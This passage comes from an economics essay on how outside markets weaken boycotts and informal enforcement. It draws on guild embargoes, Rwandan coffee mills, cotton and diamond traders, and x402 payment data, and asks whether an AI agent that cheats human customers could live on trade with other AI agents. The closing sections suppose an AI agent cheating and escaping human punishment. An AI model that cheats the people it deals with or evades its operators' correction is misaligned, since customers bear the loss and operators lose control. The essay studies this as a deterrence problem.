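Nobody can leave the community in these models, so the effect of an outside market has to be inferred. A cheat with access to a market that the breakdown doesn't reach can move there the day after cheating. He then gets at least what he would get under a boycott, so in the running example contagion, like a boycott, can't deter him once w̄ passes 5.6. Contagion probably fails at a lower w̄ than that, because it takes time to spread, while a boycott stops his trade at once. If he can cheat one more unsuspecting partner before he leaves, the limit drops to just under 4.

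The victims can leave too. A cheated trader who moves to the outside market doesn't go on to cheat others in the community, so the breakdown may die out before it gets back to the person who started it. In that case, the threat of a breakdown doesn't deter even a cheat who plans to stay.

If outsiders mix with the community instead of trading separately, contagion may also fail because the population is too large. Pei notes that it can't work in a population so large that economists treat it as a continuum. A cheat in such a population has zero chance of meeting his victim again, or anyone his victim has dealt with. Ghosh and Ray also doubt that contagion can support honest trade in large anonymous populations, although they think it may well do so in small ones or where people trade mostly with neighbours.

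Contagion is fragile even without an outside market if some players have fixed habits, as Heller and Mohlin assume. A single habitual cheat will set off a breakdown whatever everyone else does, which leaves honest traders little cooperation to protect. This does not contradict Ellison, whose noise consists of occasional mistakes. But Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when every player may make a mistake in any period, cooperation is impossible if (1−δ)N^(1/4) is large, where N is the number of players. If a community grew ten-thousandfold, 1−δ would have to fall to a tenth of its value to keep that quantity the same, for example with δ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

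Punishment based on records of past conduct survives better, though not in every case. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each trader sees a small sample of how a partner treated other people. If cheating is most profitable against an honest partner, a few players with fixed habits are enough to make universal cheating the only stable outcome. Traders prefer to cheat partners who look honest, so a bad record brings better treatment. If cheating is most profitable against a partner who also cheats, honesty can survive when traders see at least two past acts. They deal honestly with a partner if the sample shows no offences, sometimes cheat if it shows one, and always cheat if it shows two or more.

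Kandori proved more generally that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone when each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with conduct according to fixed rules. But a label deters a cheat only among people who read it and act on it. He can still get w̄ in an outside market where nobody does.

### Starting again with a stranger

A cheat who can always find someone who has never heard of him needs no separate market. Ghosh and Ray study this case, in which traders choose whether to stay together and nobody learns anything about a new partner's past. The outside option is then the value of a new partnership, so it depends on how people treat newcomers. Let V_new be that value and V_next the value of continuing with the present partner, both as averages per period, and let g be the extra gain from cheating. Honesty pays if

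δ(V_next − V_new) ≥ (1−δ)g.

If new partners trade on full terms from the first day, V_next equals V_new, so the left-hand side is zero and everyone cheats. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves the same point for a society in which everyone cooperates at the first meeting. A trader who cheats each new partner and leaves at once earns the highest possible payoff in every period, so the arrangement can't last.

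Their remedy is trust-building, in which new partners stay together for a while before they start to cooperate. In the running example, suppose each new partnership earns nothing during this wait and 7 a period after that. A two-period wait lowers the average value of a fresh start to about 5.7, still slightly above the 5.6 that the community can withstand. A three-period wait lowers it to about 5.1, which is low enough. The wait also hurts honest people, who must go through it when they lose a partner through no fault of their own.

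Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also find a deterrent that reduces payoffs less than making everyone wait before cooperating. In one of their numerical examples, about 88% of the people looking for a partner cooperate immediately, while the rest cheat at the first meeting and then cooperate only with partners who also cheated. When the two kinds meet, they part at once. People who already have a good partner are reluctant to risk a bad match, which keeps most people from cheating. The average payoff is about 54 a period, compared with just under 50 if everyone waits one period before cooperating.

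Two new partners would both gain by skipping the wait. As long as everyone else makes newcomers wait, these two can cooperate fully from the start and still lose by leaving each other. If every pair reasons this way, nobody waits and traders lose nothing by leaving. Ghosh and Ray's earlier paper, *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996), solves this problem by assuming that some strangers care only about today and will cheat. A sensible trader then protects himself by starting with a small order, just as some lenders give a new client a small "testing loan". Habitual cheats ruin contagion, but here they help to keep everyone else honest because they make it risky to start again with someone new.

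An outside market can remove this protection if traders there have no reason to start slowly, for example because they take payment on the spot or hold a deposit. An excluded trader could then work on full terms at once, and in the running example his outside option would rise from 5.1 back to 7. The community could lengthen its own trial period, but that would not affect a cheat who doesn't plan to return.

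### How far self-governing trade can spread

Growth can also weaken enforcement when the new partners are more distant members of the same market. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, places traders at different distances, which may be geographic, economic or social. Distant partners have more to gain from honest trade, but they meet less often, and news of cheating is less likely to travel between them. Honest trade is then self-sustaining only between traders who are close enough. It covers the whole world only if the world is small enough, and once the world grows past that size, the distance over which trade stays honest is likely to shrink.

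Courts are expensive, so they are useful only in a large enough world. Dixit finds that even in such a world, people may be no better off than in a small community that polices itself. According to Balmaceda's summary of this work, medium-sized communities do worst. Masten and Prufer (2014) build on the same framework to compare the ranges of trading partners among whom communities and courts can secure cooperation.

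In his 2004 article, Dixit models the cost of watching for cheats. Traders are spread around a circle with a single monitor at one point, and checking a deal costs more the further away it is. If the cost rises in proportion to distance, doubling the size of the circle doubles the number of deals and quadruples the total cost. Dixit points to the Maghribis, who had to send news in individual letters to people who knew the sender well enough to believe it. Modern technology has made communication much cheaper, but he thinks accuracy is still a problem in large groups. He notes that eBay had to adopt more formal rules as it grew.

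Dixit's solution is to divide the market into smaller ones, each with its own monitor, and have the monitors share the names of cheats. If the circle is divided into ten equal parts, local checking costs a tenth as much, although sharing names adds a cost. Diamond traders have a similar system. Their world federation had twenty member exchanges when he wrote, and the one he calls the most important, in New York, had about two thousand traders. If a trader refuses to pay an award by an exchange's arbitrators, the other exchanges receive his name and photograph and display them in their clubrooms.

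This lowers a cheat's outside option because other markets join in punishing him. It works only in markets that join and whose traders refuse to deal with the people on the list. In the running example, it would fail if traders elsewhere together offered an excluded dealer more than 5.6 a period.

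## Have outside markets weakened collective punishment among people?

In theory, a boycott loses force as its target finds more trade elsewhere. This is hard to test on real traders because an outside market usually also brings new goods and new prices, either of which can end an old arrangement even if nobody is trying to escape punishment. The most careful measurement comes from coffee farming in Rwanda, where only the wronged trading partner punishes. The evidence on boycotts by whole groups is mostly historical, and much of it concerns medieval merchants who boycotted cities.

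### Embargoes by merchant guilds

Foreign merchants in medieval Europe depended on local rulers for protection. Around 1241, for example, a Fleming trading in the English town of Boston complained that a local merchant had not repaid a loan, and English merchants responded by beating and robbing the Flemings there. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds emerged so that rulers could credibly promise safety. A guild regulated the merchants of a town or region, at home and abroad. If a city abused one of them, the guild could declare an embargo, and all its members were supposed to stop trading there. The city is the potential cheat here, and its outside option is what it earns from merchants who trade there despite the embargo.

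Greif restated the argument in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which includes a model of why embargoes leak. To see how it works, suppose that x merchants bring goods worth 200x − x² to a city each year. The total is highest, at 10,000, when there are 100 merchants. The city takes 6% in tolls and spends 5% on protecting the merchants, so it makes a profit of 100 a year. Its discount factor, δ, is 0.9. (These figures are illustrative.)

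If the city leaves one of the hundred merchants unprotected, it saves 5. If only that merchant stays away afterwards, trade falls by 1 a year, which costs the city 0.01 a year in profit, so his threat to leave barely deters it. If every merchant stays away, the city loses all its future profit, worth 900 today. Leaving all hundred unprotected would save it at most 500, so an embargo that every merchant joins deters the city from failing to protect them.

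But an embargo also makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city. When 61 or fewer merchants are trading, the future tolls from any one of them are worth more than the city would save by abandoning him, so he has good reason to believe the city if it promises him safety. He may also be able to negotiate lower tolls. If 61 merchants keep trading on these terms, the city retains about 85% of its trade. In this example, that is enough for the city to profit from cheating, because abandoning the other 39 merchants saves it 195 and loses it only about 137 in future profit.

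Guilds discouraged members from breaking embargoes by threatening their income at home. A local guild often controlled retail trade in its own town and could expel members who disobeyed. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could not sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who ignored this ban had to pay five shillings. In 1343, during a Genoese embargo of Tabriz, in Persia, a Genoese merchant fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest route home, through Tabriz. His father had to justify this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the merchant because he had been forced to take that route and had carried no goods.

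The history of Bruges suggests that such discipline mattered. In 1280 German merchants and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to Aardenburg. Two years later the city made a new agreement with the Germans, but it then ignored their rights while respecting those of other foreigners. According to Greif, this was because the *Kontor*, the German merchants' local organisation, had no power over Germans outside Bruges who might come to trade there during an embargo.

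In 1284 a group of German towns embargoed Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every *Kontor*. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again, from 1307 to 1309, the other foreign merchants didn't join them, but this time the city kept its promises. The smaller boycott worked better, which fits Greif's view that the Germans had learned to control their own members. But this compares only two boycotts of Bruges, 27 years apart, and other things may have changed in between.

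Bruges faced a third embargo in 1358, which some outside towns did not join. By then the German towns had formed the Hansa, a league that threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant who disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, which belonged to the Hansa, and to Kampen, which did not. Cologne refused and Kampen accepted, but Bruges still came to terms in 1360. In the toll example, a city boycotted by every guild member can safely abandon them all only if outsiders replace more than about 44% of its trade. Bruges's settlement suggests that Kampen and the other outside towns could not replace enough of the Hansa's trade.

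Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that guilds didn't need to punish embargo breakers, because they could sustain efficient trade without any internal enforcement if they could restrict their membership. Greif's own model gives some support to the idea that the number of merchants matters, since a city with only 61 merchants needs all of them. But the towns evidently took the temptation to break embargoes seriously, since the penalty for breaking one against Novgorod was death.

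Other markets can also help the people who are boycotting. In about 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and he removed the extra tariff after a year. The merchants who left Bruges in 1280 could trade in Aardenburg. Members of a boycott lose less when they have somewhere else to trade. A growing outside market can therefore make them more willing to join one, though it also gives the target more ways to escape.

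### The !Kung and the market

The !Kung of the Kalahari lived by hunting and gathering. A hunter who killed a large animal shared the meat outside his immediate family, and the people who received it owed him a favour. People also gave knives and iron spears to partners who were not relatives, at irregular intervals, so that one partner was always in the other's debt. Huts faced the centre of the village and hearths stood outside, so neighbours could see what everyone was eating.

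Kranton relies on John Yellen's 1990 account of how the !Kung changed after they came into contact with farming communities and Botswana's government encouraged trade between them. The !Kung took up farming and began to hoard goods instead of depending on gifts. Their huts no longer faced inward, and they moved their hearths inside.

One of Kranton's explanations is that the market weakened the punishment for refusing to share, because someone who can buy food and tools loses less when the neighbours stop giving them. The market also sold things that the !Kung had never had, so sharing became less attractive even to people who had always honoured their debts. Yellen gave more weight to this easy access to goods. Privacy may have weakened the old system further, because neighbours could no longer see who had food to share.

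The outside option was therefore one of several changes, and Yellen's account can't show how much each contributed. It does fit the prediction in Kranton's model that a market can destroy an efficient system of favours, since Yellen believed the !Kung's traditional way of life was more efficient than farming.

### Coffee mills in Rwanda

Coffee farmers in Rwanda sell their coffee cherries to mills, which must process them within hours of picking. Farmers and mills often rely on promises that no court will enforce. Before the harvest, a mill may give a farmer loans and supplies. At harvest, the farmer may deliver cherries partly on credit and wait until after the season for a second payment. Later, the mill may lend the farmer money for school fees or other expenses. The farmer can break the agreement by taking the supplies and selling to another mill, or the mill can break it by keeping the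 second payment. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported second payments said they had experienced a default.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, tested whether these agreements survive when farmers have more mills to choose from. In 2012, they surveyed almost all of the country's 214 mills and five randomly chosen farmers near each mill. They combined the answers into an index of how much each mill and its farmers relied on informal promises. Each additional mill within 10 km was associated with an index 0.116 standard deviations lower.

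That comparison could be misleading, since new mills might open where farmers are unusually skilled or existing mills are badly run. To get around this, Macchiavello and Morjaria used an engineering plan from the early 2000s that nobody had fully put into practice. It identified good sites by their distance from springs and roads, their elevation and the number of coffee trees nearby. Macchiavello and Morjaria used these criteria to score every square kilometre of the country. They compared mills whose surroundings were equally suitable within 5 km but differed in the ring between 5 and 10 km away. A ring with better sites should attract more competitors without otherwise affecting how the mill in the middle treats its farmers.

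An increase of one standard deviation in the ring's score led to 1.61 more competitors and lowered the index by 0.455 standard deviations, which works out to a fall of about 0.283 standard deviations per extra competitor. The decline was gentler for mills with fewer than four competitors than for those with more, as one would expect if many agreements survive until competition passes some threshold. Loans before the harvest, credit during it and help afterwards all declined by similar amounts, but very short-term credit, which requires less trust, did not change.

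A ring with good mill sites might also have better roads and more jobs, which would give farmers other reasons to need the mill less. Macchiavello and Morjaria found similar results when they left roads and coffee trees out of the scores. They also found no relationship between the scores and farmers' wages, other sources of income or access to savings accounts. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It falls to 0.182 in one version that leaves coffee trees out of the controls as well as the scores.

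The outside option seems to be only part of the cause. Among farmers with the same number of competing mills around them, those closer to the competitors could earn more elsewhere and had weaker agreements with their own mill, as the honesty condition predicts. But competitors too far away for a farmer to use also weakened that farmer's agreement. They took business from the farmer's mill and reduced its profits, which made it less likely to stay open and keep its promises. The farmer could therefore expect less from staying loyal.

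Farmers did not benefit from the extra choice. Each additional mill raised the price they reported by only about 1% and cut their coffee revenue by around 8%, although the revenue estimate is fairly imprecise. Many farmers want some of their income after the harvest, which the second payment used to provide. When they couldn't count on that payment, they dried more coffee at home to sell later. They earned about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries that way, compared with 200 from a mill.

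This is strong evidence that outside buyers can undermine informal promises, but it does not directly test a boycott. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's model, a farmer who breaks a promise loses only the mill he cheated as a buyer, and farmers are too scattered to punish a mill together. If every mill refused to buy from a farmer who had cheated any of them, an extra mill would not give him another buyer. The study also measures the effect of one more competitor on mills that had six competitors on average, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a first competitor.

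### Cotton and diamonds

American cotton merchants have used exclusion successfully for much longer. Bernstein (2001) studied them in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, using interviews, trade rules and arbitration records. Since the mid-1800s they have settled most disputes before arbitrators from their own trade. The Memphis Cotton Exchange's ninety member firms typically handled about 75% of the US cotton trade and 35% of the world's. Between 1978 and 1991 the exchange's arbitrators took an average of 39 days to decide a case. A merchant who ignored their decision risked expulsion, which the trade publicised widely. Bernstein found that merchants usually paid promptly unless bankrupt or close to it.

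An expelled merchant had poor prospects because membership of a shippers' association was essential for international trade and greatly affected profits at home. A court could cancel a bankrupt merchant's debts, but his association would suspend him, and the members could keep him out until he had repaid the debts in full. Some merchants repaid everything after the members first refused to readmit them.

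Textile mills bought cotton from these merchants and used some of the same arbitrators, but the mills' association did not expel mills that ignored a decision. Bernstein suggests this may be because a mill could make a profit without being a member. There were few mills, however, so merchants soon heard which ones had refused to pay. They then stopped selling to those mills, charged them more or demanded cash before delivery, which affected the mills more than expulsion would have.

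By the late 1990s, merchants expelled from the exchange lost less than before in some ways. Membership had given them crop reports, weather forecasts and cotton prices from New York and Liverpool, which used to be too expensive for one trader to buy alone but had become cheap. The exchange could also auction a defaulter's membership to pay his debt, but a membership once worth about $20,000 was now worth $2,500. Merchants still complied, which suggests that they worried more about losing their trading partners.

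The merchants faced other pressures besides exclusion. The winner of a dispute could ask a court to enforce the decision, though winners rarely needed to. Many merchants also expected to pass their firms to their sons and retire among the people they had traded with, and new customers elsewhere could not replace those relationships.

Diamond dealers have had even more reason to rely on exclusion. They often sell on credit, so one dealer may hold hundreds of stones he has not paid for and could steal. The network of exchanges that Dixit describes made it harder for a defaulter to start again in another city. Many dealers also belonged to close Orthodox Jewish communities, where cheating could damage their standing among family and neighbours. De Beers long controlled much of the diamond supply, so an outcast probably had few other places to buy stones.

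Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that diamond merchants have since come to trust each other less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. New mines in Australia, Siberia and West Africa have also weakened De Beers's control of supply. The decline in trust does not prove that outside markets undermined the boycott, because dealers who no longer trust the arbitrators may ignore their decisions and trade with people the arbitrators have condemned. A cheat could then find work within the trade even if outside markets offered nothing new.

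### Economic sanctions and laboratory markets

Governments also punish by refusing to trade. Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and Export Deflection*, used customs records to follow Iranian non-oil exporters from 2006 to 2011. About two thirds of the exports that sanctions appeared to have destroyed in 2008 had moved to countries that did not impose them. Exporters had to lower their prices to sell there, so their outside option was worse than their original trade but still substantial.

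The outside market clearly softened the punishment in this case, because exporters in the data found other buyers. But the sanctions were meant to change the Iranian government's behaviour, not to make exporters honest. Haidar therefore measures how much lost trade other countries can replace, but does not show whether a threat of exclusion would have prevented cheating. For comparison, the city in the toll example could safely abandon its merchants if outsiders replaced two thirds of its trade at the same profit.

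Laboratory experiments can change the outside option while keeping the rest of the market much the same. In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2012), people played firms and workers, and nobody could enforce an agreement about effort. In one market, workers outnumbered jobs, so a worker who lost an employer might end up unemployed. In the other, jobs outnumbered workers, so a worker who shirked could easily move to another firm.

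Long-term relationships were less common when jobs were plentiful, but workers still put in high effort because firms paid good workers more than the going wage. Under the honesty condition, raising pay is the right response to a rise in w̄, but it works only if firms can afford it. The Rwandan mills were less able to do so, because the competition that improved farmers' alternatives also reduced the mills' profits.

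The firms in this experiment could punish a worker only by ending their own relationship with him. *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2019) studies multilateral punishment under uncertainty. Uncertainty makes a boycott harder to use fairly, because a merchant who receives less money than expected may not know whether his overseas agent stole some of it or prices were low. A more direct test of the theory would let a whole group boycott a cheat and vary how much he could earn in a separate market.

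### Where exclusion held and where it leaked

Whether exclusion works depends more on how much of the lost trade outsiders can replace, and the price they pay, than on whether any outsiders are willing to deal. Bruges found outsiders willing to trade during the embargo of 1358 and still gave in. Iranian exporters found enough buyers to replace much of the trade they had lost.

Exclusion was strongest when the group also controlled access to customers outside it. An expelled cotton merchant could not switch to international trade, because that required membership too. A Rwandan coffee farmer, by contrast, could take his cherries to another mill without anyone's permission.

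Outside markets are most likely to weaken a boycott when outsiders don't need to trust the person they deal with. A mill that pays cash for cherries already on its scales takes little risk, so it has little reason to ask whether the farmer cheated someone else. Such trade can weaken a boycott even if nobody in the outside market approves of cheating.

Groups could withstand some outside competition if their members stood to lose more than one line of trade. Guild members risked their privileges at home, and cotton merchants risked their place in a community. These risks deterred members from cheating and from trading with cheats. The !Kung also had close ties, but the market changed both what they wanted from one another and what they could get elsewhere.

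## How much do AI agents trade with each other today?

An AI agent can withstand a boycott by human customers only if other AI agents buy enough from it to replace most of the lost income. At the end of 2026, the recorded trade between agents could replace that much income for only a few sellers. The most detailed records come from x402, a payment system that software can use without a person approving each purchase. It has handled well over a hundred million payments, but most were between accounts that appear to be linked.

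### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an AI agent needs the current price of a product, and a website sells that information for a fifth of a cent. The agent sends an ordinary web request. The website's server replies with the code 402 ("Payment Required"), the amount due and the account to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation to transfer exactly that amount. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, posts the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions) and pays the ledger's fee. The server then sends the information. The money is usually USDC, a digital token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar.

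Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that the web's engineers set aside code 402 for payments in 1997, but fixed card fees made payments of less than a dollar uneconomic. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in May 2025. A developer typically puts an allowance in the agent's wallet, its account on the ledger, and the agent spends it while working. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis studied x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, and found that more than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

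If there were enough buyers who risked only a fraction of a cent at a time, a cheat could still sell to them, just as farmers can sell to the Rwandan mills that pay cash for coffee cherries.

### Separating real trade from manufactured trade

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. These payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

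Operators have reasons to inflate the number of payments, because public rankings sort services by that number and promoters of some crypto tokens cite it. Inflating it is also nearly free for operators, because the facilitator pays the ledger's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments would total about $356,000.

Investigators usually spot fake trading by looking for activity around the clock, payments of identical amounts, or many wallets with the same source of funds. None of these is suspicious in an AI agent, which can run all day and night, often pays a fixed price per request, and may get its money from a company that runs thousands of wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipients sent it next. They put wallets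 in the same cluster if they shared an unusual source of funds or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence.

Of the payments, 21.2% were classified as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a cluster that nothing left. These payments made up 54.1% of the total value. Three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times, nearly all in November 2025, and then stopped within two seconds of one another.

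Another 63.8% of the payments, with 16.8% of the value, stayed inside a linked cluster that was not completely closed. In the largest case, 337 wallets with a common funder sent 31.6 million payments to one account. That account received about $416,000 and returned 98% of it to the funder. Such payments are not between independent parties, but Ling and colleagues don't call them fake, since a company that holds wallets for its customers might settle real purchases this way.

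The remaining 15.0% of payments, worth $12.8 million, went to recipients outside any cluster that Ling and colleagues could identify. Adding the $7.4 million from the linked clusters gives $20.3 million. At most, this much could be independent trade, because they proved the rest fictitious. Only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no known link to it.

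The upper bound is about a hundred times the lower one because nearly all of the $12.8 million went to unidentified accounts. Some may belong to real businesses that never joined the catalogue, and others may be the payers' own wallets under another name. Ling and colleagues also trained statistical models to classify the payers in this group, and a majority of the models flagged 88% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is only weak evidence that the true amount is closer to the lower bound, since genuine AI agents behave in many of the same ways.

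For an excluded agent, who pays whom matters as well as the total paid. Ling and colleagues found that payments formed separate clusters, each with many payers and one recipient. Recipients rarely sent money back, and among the forty largest, the typical pair had no payers in common. In a busy market of AI agents, many sellers would also be buyers, and rival sellers would share customers. The pattern they found isn't evidence of fraud, since an honest service that bills by the request could produce it too, but it does mean that few of the recorded buyers shop around.

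Most sellers earned almost nothing. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to 811 different payment accounts, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

### Why the published totals differ

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, published by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains (Base, Solana and Polygon) since May 2025. Ling and colleagues' figures are similar when their Solana count, which used a looser method, is added to their other total. Together, the two come to 186 million payments worth $53.2 million.

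Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of this came from AI agents. The looser test counts a payer as an AI agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer has either joined a public register of AI agents or paid more than one seller. AI agents account for 7.5% of the money (roughly $1.9 million) on the looser test and 0.6% (roughly $154,000) on the stricter one.

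The stricter figure is close to Ling and colleagues' lower bound of $188,000, but this is probably a coincidence. Ling and colleagues looked for money that reached an independent service, whoever sent it, while Hodge looked for payers that behaved like AI agents. Hodge's tests could also miss many AI agents, because an agent that buys the same thing at the same price all day looks like a simple script.

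*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to 1 September 2026, reports a much smaller total of 432,913 payments worth $130,171. The total covers only payments that passed through one program on Base, the SettlementRouter, which most facilitators' transfers bypass. About 80% of the value moved on a single day in December 2025, when a chain of accounts repeatedly split $9,997 in half and passed it on. At least 42% of that day's total was the same money counted again.

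The largest total is in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which covers August 2026. Bitquery, a data company, counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, whatever it was for. One program that people use to move USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. Among the payments small enough to come from AI agents, 83% came from two repeating loops. In one, the same wallet had paid the same seller about three times a second for 52 days. Without the loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remained.

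| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | After further filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $188,000 to $20.3 million may be independent trade |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $154,000 to $1.9 million appears to come from AI agents |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026, without known fake and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | None |
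| Shen and colleagues | One program on Base, November 2025 to August 2026 | 0.4 million | $130,171 | About $26,000 without the busiest day |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026, all payments of this type | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion | $317 million without the transfer program |

Chainalysis has the most recent total for Base. It counted more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026. That is barely above Ling and colleagues' count for June, even though Bitquery found 9.7 million payments on Base in August alone. The three evidently counted payments differently, so we can't calculate growth by subtracting one total from another.

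### Who is buying and who is selling

None of these figures measures trade between AI agents, because a ledger records wallets and not what controls them. The buyer may be an ordinary script, and the seller is often a business run by people. According to Chainalysis, AI agents use x402 to buy computing power, up-to-date web data and tools for checking code, all of which companies commonly sell. An AI agent that pays a human-run data service isn't trading with another AI agent, but the payment does show that an AI buyer exists, and an excluded agent could try to win its business.

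The timing of payments gives some evidence of who wants the purchases. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, where 0 means no change. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious group. The catalogue payers, who are the more credible customers, therefore seem to follow human working hours. If people are behind these purchases, they could also tell their software which sellers to avoid.

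Data from systems designed for deals between AI agents come closer to a direct measure. *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, published by the small data site ASPERN, tracks the Agent Commerce Protocol, which AI agents use to hire one another. By late October 2026 it had counted 413,569 jobs between agents on Base, 1,179 listed suppliers and about $1.0 million in payments since the start, or less than $900 per supplier. Nobody has confirmed that an AI is on both sides of each job. Of the 39,843 wallets that had made an agent payment in ASPERN's data, the site could match only 584 to a named agent.

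Card companies are building their own systems, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives an AI agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. The agent buys space on social media, images, music and a script. At least some of that money goes to ordinary companies such as TikTok. Roberts doesn't say how much money passes through Mastercard's system.

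Mastercard built these tools on x402, which can carry instructions for card payments as well as USDC. Card payments would not appear on a public ledger, so the totals above may miss a growing share of the trade. They may also miss payments made through the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo. Visa reports that the protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, in spring 2026, but Dune's *Agentic payments*, a guide to one of the main datasets, notes that the data exclude the protocol's payments outside the blockchain. The totals also leave out some blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports a month of heavy x402 traffic on that network, which none of the counts in the table covers.

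### Markets with AI agents on both sides

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a real market of this kind for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes it as a classified-ads marketplace for staff in its San Francisco office. The broadcaster NDTV reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend on colleagues' belongings. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then negotiated with one another.

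AI agents did the buying and selling in these negotiations, but people owned the goods and the money. If the staff had decided to boycott a colleague, they could have told their agents not to deal with his. In this kind of market, a person whom everyone is boycotting can still trade only if the other agents ignore the people they represent.

Researchers have also built simulated markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) has AI agents buy and sell, again on behalf of human users. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which each AI agent receives tasks that it may not do itself. It must advertise them to the other agents, which can see its reputation and submit sealed bids. These experiments can test how AI agents choose partners and set prices, but not how much they would buy from each other if left alone, because the designers required them to trade.

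### What an excluded agent could earn

Hodge estimates AI agents' spending on x402 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month from human customers. In the running example, the threat of exclusion works as long as the agent's outside income stays below about 79% of its honest income, or about $790 a month. To reach that amount, the agent would have to receive 7% to 16% of everything AI agents spend on x402. Even if excluded agents made every sale, at most about thirteen of them could escape punishment at once.

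The result is less reassuring under Hodge's looser test, by which AI agents have spent about $120,000 a month on average. One excluded agent would need less than 1% of that spending to replace its income from people, and about 150 such agents could do so at once. An agent that earns only a few dollars a month from people could replace the money even more easily, though it would also lose little in a boycott.

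These figures can't be used to calculate p, the chance that an excluded agent finds a partner in a given period, because failed searches leave no record. The best substitute is the share of sellers that keep trading. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the wallets that received a payment on Base in July 2026 received another in August. Many were probably abandoned experiments, so this is not an estimate of p. About three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that had received at least ten payments in July were still trading. An agent with regular AI customers might therefore keep them after people exclude it, but one that starts looking only after it is excluded is likely to struggle.

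The technical barriers to a larger market are falling quickly. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business made payments by AI agents generally available in August. According to Chainalysis, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects exponential growth because activity attracts more activity, much as in Kranton's model.

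So far, though, activity has fallen as quickly as it rose. Payments through the program that Shen and colleagues tracked peaked at 240,098 in March 2026 and fell to 1,098 in August. On Base as a whole, the number of payers fell from about 175,000 in October 2025 to 47,000 in December, even as payments rose sharply. Payments then collapsed in January, when the largest facilitator began charging a fee, although some of the biggest operators were also winding down that month.

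If spending by AI agents doubled every three months from $11,000 a month, it would reach $1.1 million a month in about 20 months. The agent in the example would then need less than 0.1% of the market to escape punishment. The records don't show growth that steady. But an operator can turn an AI agent into a buyer within minutes, so once AI agents have something worth buying from each other, the market could grow much faster than the human markets described in earlier sections.

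## Who is punished when an AI agent is shut out?

In the honesty condition, the same party decides whether to cheat, keeps the proceeds and loses income afterwards. This was true of Maghribi overseas agents. With an AI agent, the software may decide whether to cheat while its operator keeps the proceeds. A boycott then deters cheating only if it hurts someone who can change what the agent does.

### When the operator keeps the earnings

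This is the usual arrangement today. In Anthropic's office market, the staff owned the goods and the money. Developers who use x402 typically give an agent an allowance. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists several products that let agents buy things for consumers through ordinary bank accounts and payment networks.

The honesty condition then applies to the operator, so the agent doesn't have to care about money. W is what the agent brings in by dealing honestly, w̄ is what the operator can earn after the boycott, and δ depends on the operator's patience. Operators who stand to lose enough have a reason to test their agents, change their instructions or switch them off.

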